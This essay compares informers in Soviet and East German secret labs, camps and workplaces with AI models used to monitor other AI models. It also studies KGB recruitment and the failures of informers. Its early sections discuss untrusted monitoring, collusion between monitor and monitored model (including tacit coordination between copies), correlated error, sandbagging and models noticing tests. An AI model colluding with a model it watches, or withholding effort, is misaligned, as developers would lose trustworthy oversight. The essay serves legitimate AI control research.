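# Informers in secret research establishments and what they suggest about AI models monitoring each other

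## Informers, secret laboratories and AI monitors: the terms of the comparison

In mutual surveillance, members of a group watch each other without knowing which of the others report. The secret police of the Soviet Union and East Germany used it for decades, among scientists as well as the wider population. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem. Their models produce more work than people can check, so developers have other models check it, without being sure they can trust those models either. Both cases raise the question of whether people or machines that nobody trusts can keep watch on each other.

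### Informers and the places where they worked

An informer is someone who secretly reports on colleagues or fellow prisoners to a security service while living or working among them. The handler is the security officer who recruits the informer, sets the tasks and checks the reports. The handler usually cannot join the group, which makes the informer useful but also makes it hard for the handler to tell a good report from a bad one.

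In East Germany the service was the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, which existed from February 1950 to January 1990. Münkel writes in *State Security*, a reader on the Stasi, that the ruling party waged "an unofficial civil war against its own population" with its help. The Stasi called its informers unofficial collaborators (*inoffizielle Mitarbeiter*, or IM). The Stasi Records Archive, in *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, counts about 189,000 of them in 1989, roughly one for every 90 citizens. The largest class reported on workplaces, including research institutes. Recruits committed themselves in writing or orally, and their motives included political conviction, a sense of duty, fear of reprisals and hope of advancement. An informer who is afraid has different reasons to leave something out than one who believes in the work.

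A sharashka was a Soviet prison laboratory, of a kind that operated from the 1920s to the 1950s, in which arrested scientists and engineers did research for the state. In May 1930 a secret circular ordered that specialists convicted of "wrecking", the Soviet term for sabotage, be put to work on secret-police premises. In 1938 Lavrenty Beria, a senior officer of the NKVD (the secret police of the day), created a department to run the prison design bureaus. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket designer Sergei Korolev both passed through the system. According to *Science in the Sharashki*, a popular account in Lateral Magazine, the Bolsheviks did not trust engineers educated before the revolution but needed them because the younger "red specialists" had less experience. Imprisoning the experts let the state use their skills without having to trust them. Prisoners in a sharashka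 usually lived much better than those in an ordinary camp, mainly because they escaped hard labour, so they had a good deal to lose.

A closed city was a guarded Soviet town, left off maps and built around secret research or production. Most of its residents were free, privileged citizens. The best known is Arzamas-16, about 250 miles from Moscow, where the Soviet Union developed its first atomic and hydrogen bombs. *Soviet Closed Cities* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) dates the founding of its laboratory to April 1946 and its complete isolation to 1948. Scientists there wrote their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists. They used code words ("zero points" for neutrons), and the leading physicists had bodyguards around the clock. Informers worked among them too, but the city also relied on barbed wire, guards, good salaries and better food than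 the rest of the country had, so it is hard to credit the informers in particular with anything the city achieved or prevented.

### Why developers use models to check models

Human checking is slow and costly, and the volume of AI output keeps rising. In March 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that human review had become a bottleneck, with many changes only skimmed. The company began using teams of AI agents to review changes, though a person still gave the final approval. Reviews took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

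Developers use the method to find bugs, which is fairly harmless, but they also apply it to safety itself. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. They add that nobody has verified whether the overseers share their developers' aims.

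An AI monitor is an AI model that checks the work or behaviour of another AI model. It is untrusted if its developer cannot rule out that it has aims its operators would reject, even if nobody has caught it misbehaving. A developer could instead use a weaker model, which it trusts because the model cannot plan much of a deception, but a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one has done. The Soviet leadership had a similar choice between loyal novices and suspect experts. In untrusted monitoring, the developer uses the capable model anyway, sometimes a copy of the model being monitored, and adds safeguards meant to stop the two from covering for each other.

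### Collusion and correlated error

Collusion here means cooperation between watcher and watched to keep something from those the watcher reports to. An informer who hears a colleague plan an escape and leaves it out of the report is colluding if the two have an understanding. The colleague may offer a side payment, which is anything of value given in return for the informer's silence, such as money, a favour or a share of the credit for a result. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many promising approaches to safe AI depend on AI systems not cooperating with one another. Those approaches may fail if the systems learn to collude unnoticed.

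To a handler, correlated error looks the same as collusion. Two watchers can miss the same fault without cooperating, because they are alike. For example, two physicists from the same school may share a mistaken belief about a reactor, and neither reports the danger because neither sees it.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can cost. Suppose that two checkers each judge 90 items in 100 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both go wrong on the same item about once in 100. If they are so alike that their mistakes coincide, both go wrong on ten, and the second checker has added nothing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of this overlap, called error consistency:

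k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of items on which both checkers are right or both are wrong. Two independent checkers with 90% accuracy would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of items. If they agree on 90 items in 100, k is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, and they share five mistakes in 100 where independent checkers would share one. A k of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence.

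A high k can result from collusion as well as correlated error, since two watchers who had agreed to stay silent about the same items would also score high. The two causes need different remedies. Against collusion, an authority can reward betrayal, separate the parties or move watchers around before they grow familiar with those they watch. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list all of these among the methods that regulators use on cartels and corrupt officials. None of them helps with correlated error, which only a different kind of watcher can correct. If a handler punishes an informer for an honest blind spot, the informer will write longer reports but still miss the fault.

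Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if the agent cooperates, the copy will too. Two copies of one model could in principle keep each other's secrets on that basis without communicating. This borderline case belongs with collusion because each copy stays silent to conceal something, but an investigator would find no messages between them. Idowu and colleagues see a similar difficulty in assigning blame, since it may be nearly impossible to prove whether a language model agent meant to coordinate or merely stumbled on a pattern that benefited it.

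### Three things "kept in line" can mean

Whether informers kept researchers in line depends on what the authority wanted from them, and it wanted at least three separate things.

The authority wanted no leak or escape, meaning that the secrets and the people who knew them should stay inside. An AI model meets the same demand if it does not pass protected data to outsiders or copy itself to computers beyond its developer's control. The authority also wanted no open dissent, which covers refusal, protest, forbidden jokes and attempts to organise others. Finally, it wanted full honest effort, meaning that researchers worked as well as they could and reported truthfully what they found. Researchers who withheld effort deliberately did less or worse work than they could while appearing to comply. AI researchers speak of "sandbagging" when a model understates its abilities, for example because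 it can tell that someone is testing it.

These can occur separately. A laboratory may have no leaks or complaints while its staff do half of what they could, and a devoted physicist may work to exhaustion and then give the results to a foreign power.

Informers are best placed to catch dissent, because it consists largely of things people say and do in front of others. Leaks are harder to catch because the person leaking hides them, but somebody might witness a meeting or notice a missing document, and evidence may emerge years later from the side that received the information. Withheld effort need not involve any act. To detect it, an informer has to compare the work a colleague did with the work that colleague could have done, which nobody can observe. The comparison is even harder in research, because honest experiments often fail, and a physicist who quietly drops a promising idea leaves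 the same notebook as one who never had it. Only another expert could guess at the difference, but that expert may have private reasons to keep quiet, and the handler, a police officer, can't check the guess.

Prisoners found ways to cheat the measurement of their work even when they were felling trees, which are much easier to count than ideas. In the logging camp at Perm-36, according to the World Monuments Fund's *Tales From the Gulag*, the authorities fed prisoners by how much they worked. Those who survived were the younger and stronger, or those who had learned to cheat the guards who measured their effort.

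Researchers can work hard and still fail to be honest. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag*, a study based on declassified camp archives, finds that scientists in camp laboratories had to produce work agreeable to their administrators, and so kept silent about the mass starvation and forced labour around them. This made the science worse, but an informer would have had nothing to report, because the researchers were doing what the administrators wanted.

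### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of source covers all three outcomes, and each has a bias that one needs to know in advance.

Police archives and case files offer the closest view from inside the system, and can show how officers recruited informers, what they asked for and what they did with the answers. But files record what officers wanted recorded, which in the worst years included a great deal of invention. A historian of Stalin's Terror, writing for History News Network, says that nearly everyone the state executed in 1937–38 was innocent of the charges, although many had confessed. *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records* (Harrison, 2016) partly defends the files, arguing that investigators could not invent freely but filled gaps in the facts with whatever the leadership already believed. Under Stalin, that meant hidden enemies in league with foreign powers. Stalin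 explained missing proof by saying that experienced conspirators leave no documents. After his death, the leadership demanded much stronger evidence before an arrest. A historian who knows what the leaders believed in a given year can therefore allow for much of the distortion.

That is a reasonable defence of the files as a source on what the police did, but it helps less with how well they did it. The police recorded an arrest as a success whether or not the prisoner had done anything, and a spy whom no informer noticed left no entry. Even simple counts need care. In 2013 the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk disputed the figure of 189,000 Stasi informers, and the registers behind it include many people who never reported anything. The gaps are wider for the Soviet police. David-Fox (2023) calls the state of knowledge "highly uneven", decades after the archives began to open. Individual case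 files, such as the one the secret police kept on the physicist Lev Landau, are vivid, but a file on a famous man may not be typical.

Memoirs record what the police did not write down, such as whom people suspected, what they stopped saying, and how they worked when they thought nobody could tell. They are the best source on withheld effort, because the person who withheld it is often the only witness. But memoirs come from survivors, and those about the sharashkas often come from people who later became eminent. Someone who held back may exaggerate it as resistance, while someone who worked hard for the jailers may prefer to dwell on the informers. Former informers have little reason to write memoirs. The most famous portrait of a sharashka, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *In the First Circle*, is a novel, though it draws closely on his own imprisonment.

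The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, makes up for one weakness of the police files. Historians now know the identities of several spies who worked there undetected, so we can examine what the watchers missed as well as what they caught. The comparison covers only leaks, and only the spies who have since been identified. It has little bearing on withheld effort, because the workforce mostly wanted the project to succeed.

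Statistical studies can compare places that had many informers with places that had few, and so estimate effects on trust or income that no participant could have seen. But they describe whole populations, and their findings may not apply to a single laboratory. The studies also need to rule out the possibility that the police sent more informers to places that were already different. Experiments on people avoid that problem by assigning the surveillance at random, but they are short and their stakes are small, because experimenters cannot threaten volunteers with punishments like a labour camp.

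Unlike historians, researchers who experiment on AI models can plant the misconduct themselves, so they know exactly what a monitor should have reported, and they can run the same scene thousands of times. But the experiments may not be realistic. Casper and Mindermann warn that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. In many experiments, researchers also tell the models to collude, and the resulting behavior may not resemble collusion that arises without instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that published detectors could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that received the same instruction and refused.

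## Secret police records on recruiting and checking informers

In March 1961 the head of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania sent Moscow a batch of reports on informers who had turned out well. The KGB was the Soviet secret police from 1954 to 1991, and a group at its headquarters was gathering examples of good practice for its officers. *Contracting for Counterintelligence* (Harrison, 2019) studies 21 such reports, 20 written between 1961 and 1964 and one in 1975. The reports show, step by step, how the KGB thought it should turn someone into an informer.

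In 1961 the Lithuanian KGB had 1,181 officers and staff in a republic of about 2.7 million people. They ran 2,904 "agents" and 2,531 "trusted persons", or about two informers for every 1,000 residents. Hornsby (2025), in *Watching, Listening and Learning*, dates the same counts to 1959. East Germany had more than five times as many informers per resident in 1989. Because informers were scarce, the KGB concentrated them on young and educated people and on workplaces in education, culture, science and industry.

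The KGB's informers included agents and trusted persons. Agents signed a pledge and took a codename, while trusted persons signed nothing and appeared in the files under initials. Trusted persons had to be politically reliable and always cooperated willingly. The KGB could force people to become agents, and they did not have to be politically reliable. A bad political record could even help, since someone who had fought for Lithuanian independence knew other people who had. All 21 of Harrison's cases are agents, and two thirds of them had a compromising past or compromising relatives.

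Harrison points out that the sample contains only successes and that such relationships often ended in failure. The reports are therefore a good guide to what the KGB was trying to do, but not to how well its average informer worked.

### From the search to the signature

The KGB usually started with a group it needed to reach, such as foreign sailors in the port of Klaipėda or nationalists back from the camps, and then looked for someone whose job or past would let them mix with that group. It wanted sociable people with good memories. A registration form from the 1970s included questions about whether the informer had personal charm and "success with women" or with men.

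Officers then checked the candidate in secret. One officer, posing as a party worker, befriended the journalist later codenamed "Neman" while they shared a room on a business trip. The agronomist "Rimkus" readily told an undercover visitor about stolen farm property but at first kept quiet about two former nationalists living nearby on forged papers. He did not know this was a test, and passed it when he eventually mentioned them too. "Petrauskas" had spent 15 years in labour camps, where he had joined in attacks on prisoners suspected of collaborating. Officers met him undercover twelve times before they believed he had changed.

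An officer openly proposed cooperation only after this. Even then, the officer might question the candidate's motives. The KGB approached "Maksim", recently out of a camp, while he was applying for a permit to live in Vilnius, and the recruiting officer asked whether he was agreeing only to get the permit.

The recruit wrote out a pledge by hand. In one surviving pledge from 1989, an agent called "Gintaras" promises only to keep the cooperation secret and to sign later documents with that name. Some pledges named a target group or a way of reporting, but they set no end date and mentioned no pay. Economists call a contract incomplete when the quality of the work matters but the parties cannot fully specify it in writing. The KGB could not list in advance everything an informer should notice, so much of the effort on both sides came after the recruit signed.

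Training covered skills such as how to approach people without arousing suspicion and what to put in a report. Some handlers assigned spy novels and discussed them with their informers. Handlers also tried to improve informers' character and politics. "Nevskii", a shipping dispatcher who spoke English and Swedish, had joined willingly but was so conceited and talkative that the sailors avoided him, and his handler had to teach him better manners. "Neris", a music student working for the port, found that sailors mainly wanted to date her, so her handler coached her to come across as serious and family-minded. After that, ships' officers sought her out, and one asked her where the industrial plants were.

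The KGB kept checking informers after it had trained them. According to eight of the 21 reports, it watched a new informer through other informers, undercover officers or eavesdropping, and the practice may have been too routine to record every time. Watchers and eavesdroppers confirmed that "Gobis", who was in contact with Israeli diplomats, reported truthfully on operational matters. They also learned that he kept asking his foreign contacts for favours, including a car and imported goods, and had left these requests out of his reports.

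The case of "Stanislav", a railway employee on the line to Poland, shows what could happen without such a check. His handler valued and trusted him. Then investigators caught one of his close colleagues smuggling goods across the border. "Stanislav" should have known about the smuggling, but he had said nothing. Harrison thinks he may have been corrupt, though the report does not establish it. If he was, the two men were colluding, and the KGB found out by accident while investigating the smuggler.

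### Consent, pressure and half-hearted work

Harrison counts 19 of the 21 agents as having consented and two as having given in to threats. Consent here meant only that nobody had voiced a threat. Most families in Lithuania had some connection with the wartime occupation or the armed resistance that followed, so a candidate could guess without being told what might happen if he refused and the KGB looked into his past. Officers recruited one young man's father to report on him. The son had grown up in South America and was agitating to go back. Harrison asks what parent would have refused, since the son was otherwise heading for a labour camp.

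The two openly coerced agents were a priest, "Beržas", and a former prisoner, "Genys". "Beržas" had diverted collective-farm timber to a private house. "Genys" was writing and distributing anti-Soviet verse, and he begged the officer not to take him back to court. The KGB reported that "Genys" agreed freely, but Harrison counts him as coerced because the officer had threatened him with new evidence.

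Of the 18 informers whose early conduct Harrison could establish, seven agreed to serve and then did as little as they could. They missed meetings, handed in reports late, or talked to the handler but declined to put anything in writing. Harrison compares them to students who freely choose a course and then skip the classes. The actor "Mindaugas" gave a new excuse each time he put off an assignment.

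The refusal to write mattered because a handler who writes up an oral report can leave things out, which is why the Stasi discouraged oral reports. An informer who writes nothing also leaves less proof of having informed. None of these agents openly refused to serve, but they withheld effort, as a reluctant researcher might. A handler could count an informer's reports but could not easily know what the informer had seen and left out.

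Handlers responded first with long political discussions and then with rewards. The priest's handler lectured him regularly on the superiority of science over religion, then gave him a valuable birthday present, after which the priest produced more information. Harrison remarks that the present may have made him feel appreciated, or perhaps more compromised. "Mindaugas" became willing to cooperate after his handler offered condolences on his mother's death and helped him with money.

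Harrison finds that agents who had consented were as likely to shirk as those the KGB had coerced. The comparison includes only two coerced agents, and of these the priest held back while "Genys" talked freely. Of the 16 who had consented, six held back. Hornsby read hundreds of files from the same archive, including many on failures, and concludes that agents recruited through *kompromat*, or compromising material, repeatedly proved unreliable. KGB guidance also described such agents as unreliable and favored patriots. Yet by the end of the 1960s, officers in Šiauliai had recruited 109 of their 195 agents with *kompromat*.

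Hornsby has the better evidence here. But officers seem to have relied on blackmail most when targeting nationalists and other committed opponents of Soviet rule, and willing informers might have done badly in those circles too.

### What the success stories leave out

The reviews that Hornsby cites suggest that ordinary informers often reported little. In Šiauliai, more than 100 agents produced nothing in 1960. A doctor codenamed "Vitautas" gave no information in several years. One officer received 21 communications from ten agents in two and a half years, while one new agent in Klaipėda, "Edit", delivered 54 reports in eight months. Some agents in the Catholic Church deliberately exposed themselves as informers, which ended their usefulness, and others kept quiet about anti-Soviet activity they knew of.

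A false report could do more harm than no report. One agent accused a colleague of holding anti-Soviet views. The handler believed it without checking and had technicians bug the colleague's flat, which took great effort. The agent had made up the accusation. The KGB had already dismissed him once for the same offence, and he had been making anti-Soviet remarks himself.

An officer typically ran about a dozen agents and could hardly give each one the hours of patient discussion that the model cases describe. Many officers met their agents only once a month. Recruitment quotas added to the problem. In Latvia, according to research that Hornsby cites, officers rushed to recruit people at the end of the month or quarter to meet their quotas, with little regard for quality.

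A 1962 audit found that some Lithuanian handlers paid agents monthly or quarterly regardless of what they produced, although the rules allowed only small payments for completed tasks. One agent who had long produced nothing received six payments in 1960–61, totalling 210 rubles. Much of this was probably laziness, but both sides gained. The handler kept a name on his list and the agent kept the money, while headquarters thought it had an informer. This comes close to collusion between the informer and the officer who was supposed to check him.

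Secrecy also failed in ordinary ways. In 1958 a worried citizen wrote to the KGB about suspicious activity in a nearby flat, which was one of the KGB's own safe houses.

### An open secret

Soviet citizens generally knew that informers existed, even though the state censored any mention of them. Harrison cites a collection of 5,852 Soviet jokes, 39 of which are about informers. In one, a man admires a foreign car outside an embassy, then panics and insists that it must be Soviet. A passer-by asks whether he really can't tell a foreign car from a Soviet one, and he replies that he can't tell an informer from a decent person at first glance.

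This knowledge helped the regime. People with a grievance could not be sure who would report it, so they kept it to themselves, never learned which colleagues shared it, and never formed a group. This can happen even in an office with no informer, provided people think it might have one. In a 1980s survey of recent Soviet émigrés, almost 80% said it was difficult or very difficult to tell who might be an informer.

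When people kept quiet out of fear, the police had nothing to record, so it is hard to tell how much dissent the fear prevented. Hornsby is confident that informers helped the KGB to stop many planned protests, but says little can be known for certain about deterrence.

The same knowledge also hindered informers, because an informer needs other people's trust. Some targets rejected an approach on mere suspicion. Some potential recruits held back because they feared exposure, and even "Rimkus" panicked briefly at the thought that his old associates might find him out if the international situation changed. The KGB spent two decades hunting the partisan leader Antanas Kraujelis. Its early agents failed because the people around him mostly did not trust them, and it made progress only after recruiting old friends of Kraujelis and of people close to him. It found him in March 1965, and he died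 in the gunfight that followed.

In *Secret Leviathan*, a later book on secrecy in the Soviet state, Harrison describes this as a problem that surveillance created for itself, because informers made people distrustful and distrust made informing harder. Economists have also linked a higher density of Stasi informers to lower trust today in parts of the former East Germany. Harrison doubts that the KGB wanted a low-trust society, since its own agents depended on trust.

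That is probably true of the country as a whole, but officers sometimes deliberately spread distrust around a particular person. When the writer Juozas Keliuotis began to complain, correctly, that there were informers among his friends, the handler of one of them looked for ways to feed the suspicion and cut him off from the young writers who visited him. In a small group, then, fear of informers could isolate someone much as an arrest would. The operation was meant to damage the group's conversation, which anyone who wanted good research from the group would try to avoid.

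### Informers in the labour camps

Camp informers faced a harder choice, because the people they reported on could feed, starve or kill them. *Corruption in the Gulag* (Heinzen, 2004) uses the archives of the Gulag, the Soviet labour camp system, to study theft and bribery between 1945 and 1953. The camp authorities used informers to watch officials as well as prisoners. Many prisoners may never have known this, and they tended to think that Moscow did nothing about corruption.

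Informers who reported on theft were only part of the network, but even they were fairly numerous. In 1952 a strict-regime camp at Norilsk with 523 prisoners had five. Maglag, a camp in the far north-east with 13,604 prisoners, had 115 in 1951, including a few of higher rank. Both camps had roughly one theft informer for every 100 to 120 prisoners.

Inspectors credited informers with foiling many escape plots, but complained that they rarely prevented theft and would not report officials they had seen committing crimes. Some of these failures had practical causes. In one camp administration in Chukotka, inspectors found that there were no informers in the warehouses, kitchens and dining rooms, where most stealing was likely to happen, and that many informers had lost contact with their handlers.

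The power that free employees held over prisoners probably mattered more. In the first half of 1947, investigators accused 5.7% of the camps' free employees of theft or of causing shortages, against 0.8% of prisoners, and the average accused employee took more than three times as much as the average accused prisoner. Employees decided what a prisoner ate and where he worked. A prisoner who reported a theft of flour might therefore be denouncing his own boss, while one who reported an escape plan pleased the camp's officials.

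Heinzen argues that in these conditions corrupt officials could secure an informer's silence with small favours. They could offer food, rest, protection, contact with family or an easier job, all of which could keep a prisoner alive. They could also send a troublesome informer to heavy labour or a punishment cell. Investigators therefore had to offer informers more than these officials did. Sometimes investigators also made threats, telling an informer that he would do the heaviest and most dangerous work unless he cooperated.

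The argument is convincing, but it rests mostly on incentives. Heinzen documents that officials took bribes for assigning prisoners to light work, and that a camp official and a colleague joined prisoners working in the kitchen to steal hundreds of kilograms of bread, flour and other food. He does not identify any informer who was paid to keep quiet. The files of the department that ran the informers were still closed when he wrote, and a successful bargain would leave little trace even there. Some informers in the camps very likely took payment for their silence, but this evidence does not show how often it happened.

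Fear of other prisoners also kept informers quiet. At a camp in the Kemerovo region of Siberia, an officer lost a list of the 41 informers he supervised. It soon reached the regional office of the state security ministry by ordinary post, with a note from the prisoners dated 27 December 1951. They wrote that they had found the list in the camp and read it, and that the chief should not drop it again. Heinzen does not know what happened to the 41, but prisoners commonly murdered those they suspected of informing. Other camps probably heard the story, so the officer's carelessness may have discouraged informers there too.

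After Stalin's death in March 1953, amnesties freed about 1.5 million of roughly 2.5 million prisoners, including thousands of informers. In August the head of the Gulag, Ivan Dolgikh, complained that officers had failed to recruit replacements and that reported theft had risen in several places. Heinzen sees a wider problem with incentives, because early release was the most valuable reward the authorities could offer an informer, and prisoners had less reason to inform if they could hope to go free anyway. The rise in reported theft may not have been due to the loss of informers, since the camps had also lost most of their inmates and passed to a different ministry within a few months, and either change could have disrupted the accounts.

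Gulag officials did try to put a value on what the informers achieved. Their summary for 1947 credited information from informers with preventing thefts worth 3.92 million rubles. Heinzen found several totals for what the camps lost that year:

| Recorded losses in 1947 (rubles) | What the total covers | Rubles lost for each ruble of theft prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4 million | Theft, shortages and embezzlement in the 76 units that sent in annual returns | 3.9 |
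| 20.8 million | The same, plus squandered property | 5.3 |
| 28.6 million | Theft and embezzlement across a wider set of camp administrations, from a report on 1948 | 7.3 |

The last total may cover only nine months of the year, since the report compares it with a nine-month figure for 1948. On these totals, informers stopped between an eighth and a fifth of the theft the authorities knew about, counting both what was lost and what was prevented. The true share was probably much smaller. Heinzen believes the great majority of economic crime by officials went undetected, and the officers who estimated the value of prevented thefts had good reason to overestimate it.

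Auditors sometimes did better than informers. In Belarus, bookkeepers and cashiers at a penal colony invented offices and work brigades and pocketed 90,000 rubles in wages until an audit exposed them. The Norilsk camp reported in late 1953 that unannounced inspections had eliminated large-scale theft there, although it was assessing itself. An auditor who arrives without warning and then leaves has less to fear from the officials than a prisoner who lives under them, and doesn't need to rely on anyone's willingness to talk.

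### From camps and ports to laboratories

These records show that informers concealed things from their handlers, who often found out only from a second source. They contain weaker evidence of collusion between informers and the people they watched. "Stanislav" may be a case of it, and Hornsby suspects that agents tipped off Kraujelis, who several times slipped away just before the KGB arrived, but both are guesses. Most of the informers' silence in the files has simpler explanations, such as religious scruples, fear or lack of interest.

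It is also uncertain how far findings about priests, dock workers and camp inmates apply to scientists. The closest evidence is from Harrison and Zaksauskienė (2014). *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* studies the KGB department responsible for Lithuania's research institutes, important factories and transport. In 1968 the department supervised 107 secure facilities, 34 of which did research and development or made electronics. It had 239 informers. The typical informer was an engineer with higher education and between 5 and 15 years' experience of informing. The KGB had recruited only five of the 239 under pressure.

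These informers were quite different from the blackmailed agents of Šiauliai. They were better placed to understand their colleagues' work, and most had presumably agreed to inform without much resistance. Unlike camp informers, they did not depend on the people they watched for food. Anyone bribing them would have had to offer something else, such as a favour at work, and the study reports no case of this. Harrison and Zaksauskienė also found no sign that KGB officers took bribes from the factories and institutes they supervised, although officers who did are unlikely to have recorded it.

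It is hard to tell what the informers in these workplaces achieved. Across the whole republic in 1967–71, the KGB received about 25 alerts of operational importance a year for every 100 informers. A senior officer noted in 1968 that the service had not identified any planted foreign agents in Lithuania in ten years. The files don't show whether there were none to find, the informers had frightened them off, or they were there and nobody noticed.

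Universities had few informers for their size. In 1969 the Kaunas polytechnic had 20 agents among 8,000 students and 1,194 academic staff. Vilnius State University had 17 in 1963, including one in chemistry and one in physics and mathematics. The academic cases Hornsby describes involve dissent by students who sang anti-Soviet songs, passed round banned poems or listened to foreign radio, and by art teachers who praised abstract painting. None concerns a researcher working below his ability.

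The KGB investigated breakdowns, fires and strikes because an enemy might have caused them. But a slow project without an accident would not have stood out in an economy full of shortages and delays.

The KGB's demands could also interfere with the work. Officers at the Elfa electrical engineering factory repeatedly told the director to remove politically unreliable employees from their duties. He found them hard to replace, so he stalled, in one case for almost twenty years, waiting for one KGB supervisor after another to move on. Directors who stalled seem to have suffered no lasting harm to their careers, and Harrison and Zaksauskienė infer that missing the production plan was worse for a director than failing the KGB. They suspect that security vetting, which put loyalty ahead of ability, also kept talented people out of responsible posts. They could not measure this loss from police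 files, but think it might be possible with the records of the factories and institutes.

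## Case files and memoirs from Soviet secret laboratories

The Lithuanian files describe hundreds of informers but hardly ever show what a watched researcher did at work each day. The KGB's material on Lev Landau has more of this detail. Landau was a theoretical physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1962, chiefly for his work on liquid helium. In the 1940s and early 1950s he also did calculations for Soviet reactors and nuclear weapons, while agents and hidden microphones recorded his opinions of the government.

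In December 1957 the KGB sent a 16-page summary of this material to Vladimir Kirillin, head of the science department of the party's Central Committee, at his request. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky later copied the document. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* is an unverified English translation by Mark Chulsky, and the archive's editor has rewritten some of the English. The archive also has a second translation of a short passage, *19 December 1957 no number* (2016). Landau calls the Hungarian rebels of 1956 a "heroic nation" in one translation and a "warrior-nation" in the other. The sense is the same, so the gist is probably reliable even if individual words are not.

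### Landau's arrest and release

Landau had already been in prison once. In December 1936, while teaching part-time at Kharkov University in Ukraine, he quarrelled with the rector, and seven colleagues and students resigned from their teaching posts to support him. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov (Physics World, 2002) writes that speakers at a public meeting denounced the resignations as a strike against the Soviet system. Landau left for Moscow, where the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa gave him a job. Six months later the purges reached Kharkov's physics institute. The police forced several of its top scientists to confess to espionage and sabotage, and some named Landau in their confessions. The state executed these scientists, including Lev Shubnikov, who had led the first Soviet laboratory to liquefy helium.

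The police arrested Landau in late April 1938. Part of the evidence was a May Day leaflet that called on workers to resist Stalin's "clique". Kojevnikov thinks the leaflet was probably genuine and that Landau at least approved it. Boris Ioffe, one of Landau's students, doubts this in his memoirs, *Без ретуши* (*Without Retouching*, 2004). He points out that the file holds only a typed copy, that the police shot people for much less, and that Landau was too rational to write something that could achieve nothing except his own arrest. Landau's friend M. A. Korets, the supposed author, said in the 1970s that he had written it. Ioffe suspects that Korets found this easier than admitting he had signed a false confession under torture. We can't tell from the file alone whether the police caught a real act of dissent within days or invented one.

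Kapitsa wrote to Stalin immediately and got no answer. A year later he wrote to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau's help to understand his own discoveries about helium. This letter worked, and the police released Landau in April 1939, after Kapitsa promised in writing that Landau would commit no further "counter-revolutionary" acts. Two years later Landau published his theory of superfluidity, the flow of liquid helium without friction. The state never withdrew the charges, and Landau knew it. Ioffe once heard him say that he would not have survived another two months in prison.

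The KGB's summary gives a similar reason for Landau's release, that he was a prominent scientist. It dates his arrest to 1939, a year after it happened.

### What the agents and microphones recorded

The KGB called Landau "definitely an anti-Soviet person", based on reports from many agents around him and on "operative technology", its term for listening devices. The entries for 1947 to 1955 seem to come mostly from agents. Entries from autumn 1956 onward include dated conversations in Landau's flat, some with visitors the KGB couldn't identify, which suggests that microphones had picked them up. On 30 September 1956 an equipment fault left gaps in the record of a conversation between Landau and his close collaborator Evgeny Lifshitz.

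Landau told his visitors that criminals ran the country and that Lenin had been the first fascist. He admired the Hungarian uprising, which Soviet troops had crushed, and thought a military coup was likely in the Soviet Union. In January 1957 he told an agent whom he trusted that a revolution, which had seemed a ridiculous idea a year earlier, was now possible. He also told the agent "You and I are cowards" after reading aloud a speech in which the writer Konstantin Paustovsky had attacked the bureaucracy.

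According to the KGB, Landau kept scientists outside his inner circle away from his seminar in 1951 and 1952. Ioffe, who attended the seminar, remembers that anyone could take part. If Landau did restrict it, the precaution failed, because some of the agents belonged to the circle. Landau does not seem to have chosen people for their discretion. Ioffe warned him against taking on a graduate student, Khozyainov, whom the university had moved into theoretical physics to strengthen it politically. Landau replied that Khozyainov had passed his entrance examinations. Khozyainov became party secretary of the institute and, during the antisemitic campaign of 1952, tried to have Landau replaced as head of theory. Ioffe does not call him an informer and thinks he may have been following orders. The institute dismissed Khozyainov soon after Stalin's death.

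The KGB also recorded a leak that ten years of surveillance of Landau had not prevented. In May 1957 the American physicist Victor Weisskopf came to Moscow for a conference, and Landau gave him a list of Soviet scientists to invite to the United States, several of whom did highly secret work. Landau told him that one of them, Igor Tamm, had worked on calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and that Landau himself had done so to a lesser extent. This revealed who had worked on the weapons, but apparently nothing about how the weapons worked.

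### How hard Landau worked on the bomb

According to the KGB, Landau was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible. He said a reasonable person should stay as far as possible from such practical work, but should take great care over every refusal. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science, in which he was falling behind, if it were not for "Clause 5", the passport entry that recorded him as Jewish. The secret projects gave him "some influence". That month the Soviet press was accusing a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders, so he had reason to want protection. He said he did not care whether Soviet physics ranked first or tenth, because he had been reduced to "an educated slave". Kojevnikov quotes the phrase as "scientific slave", presumably a different translation of the same Russian.

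In the same summary, however, the KGB wrote that Landau's work consisted mainly of specific tasks, which he performed "in good faith". The archives of the atomic project support this. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008) finds that Landau made an important contribution to reactor theory and to the calculations behind the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. In January 1954 the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours.

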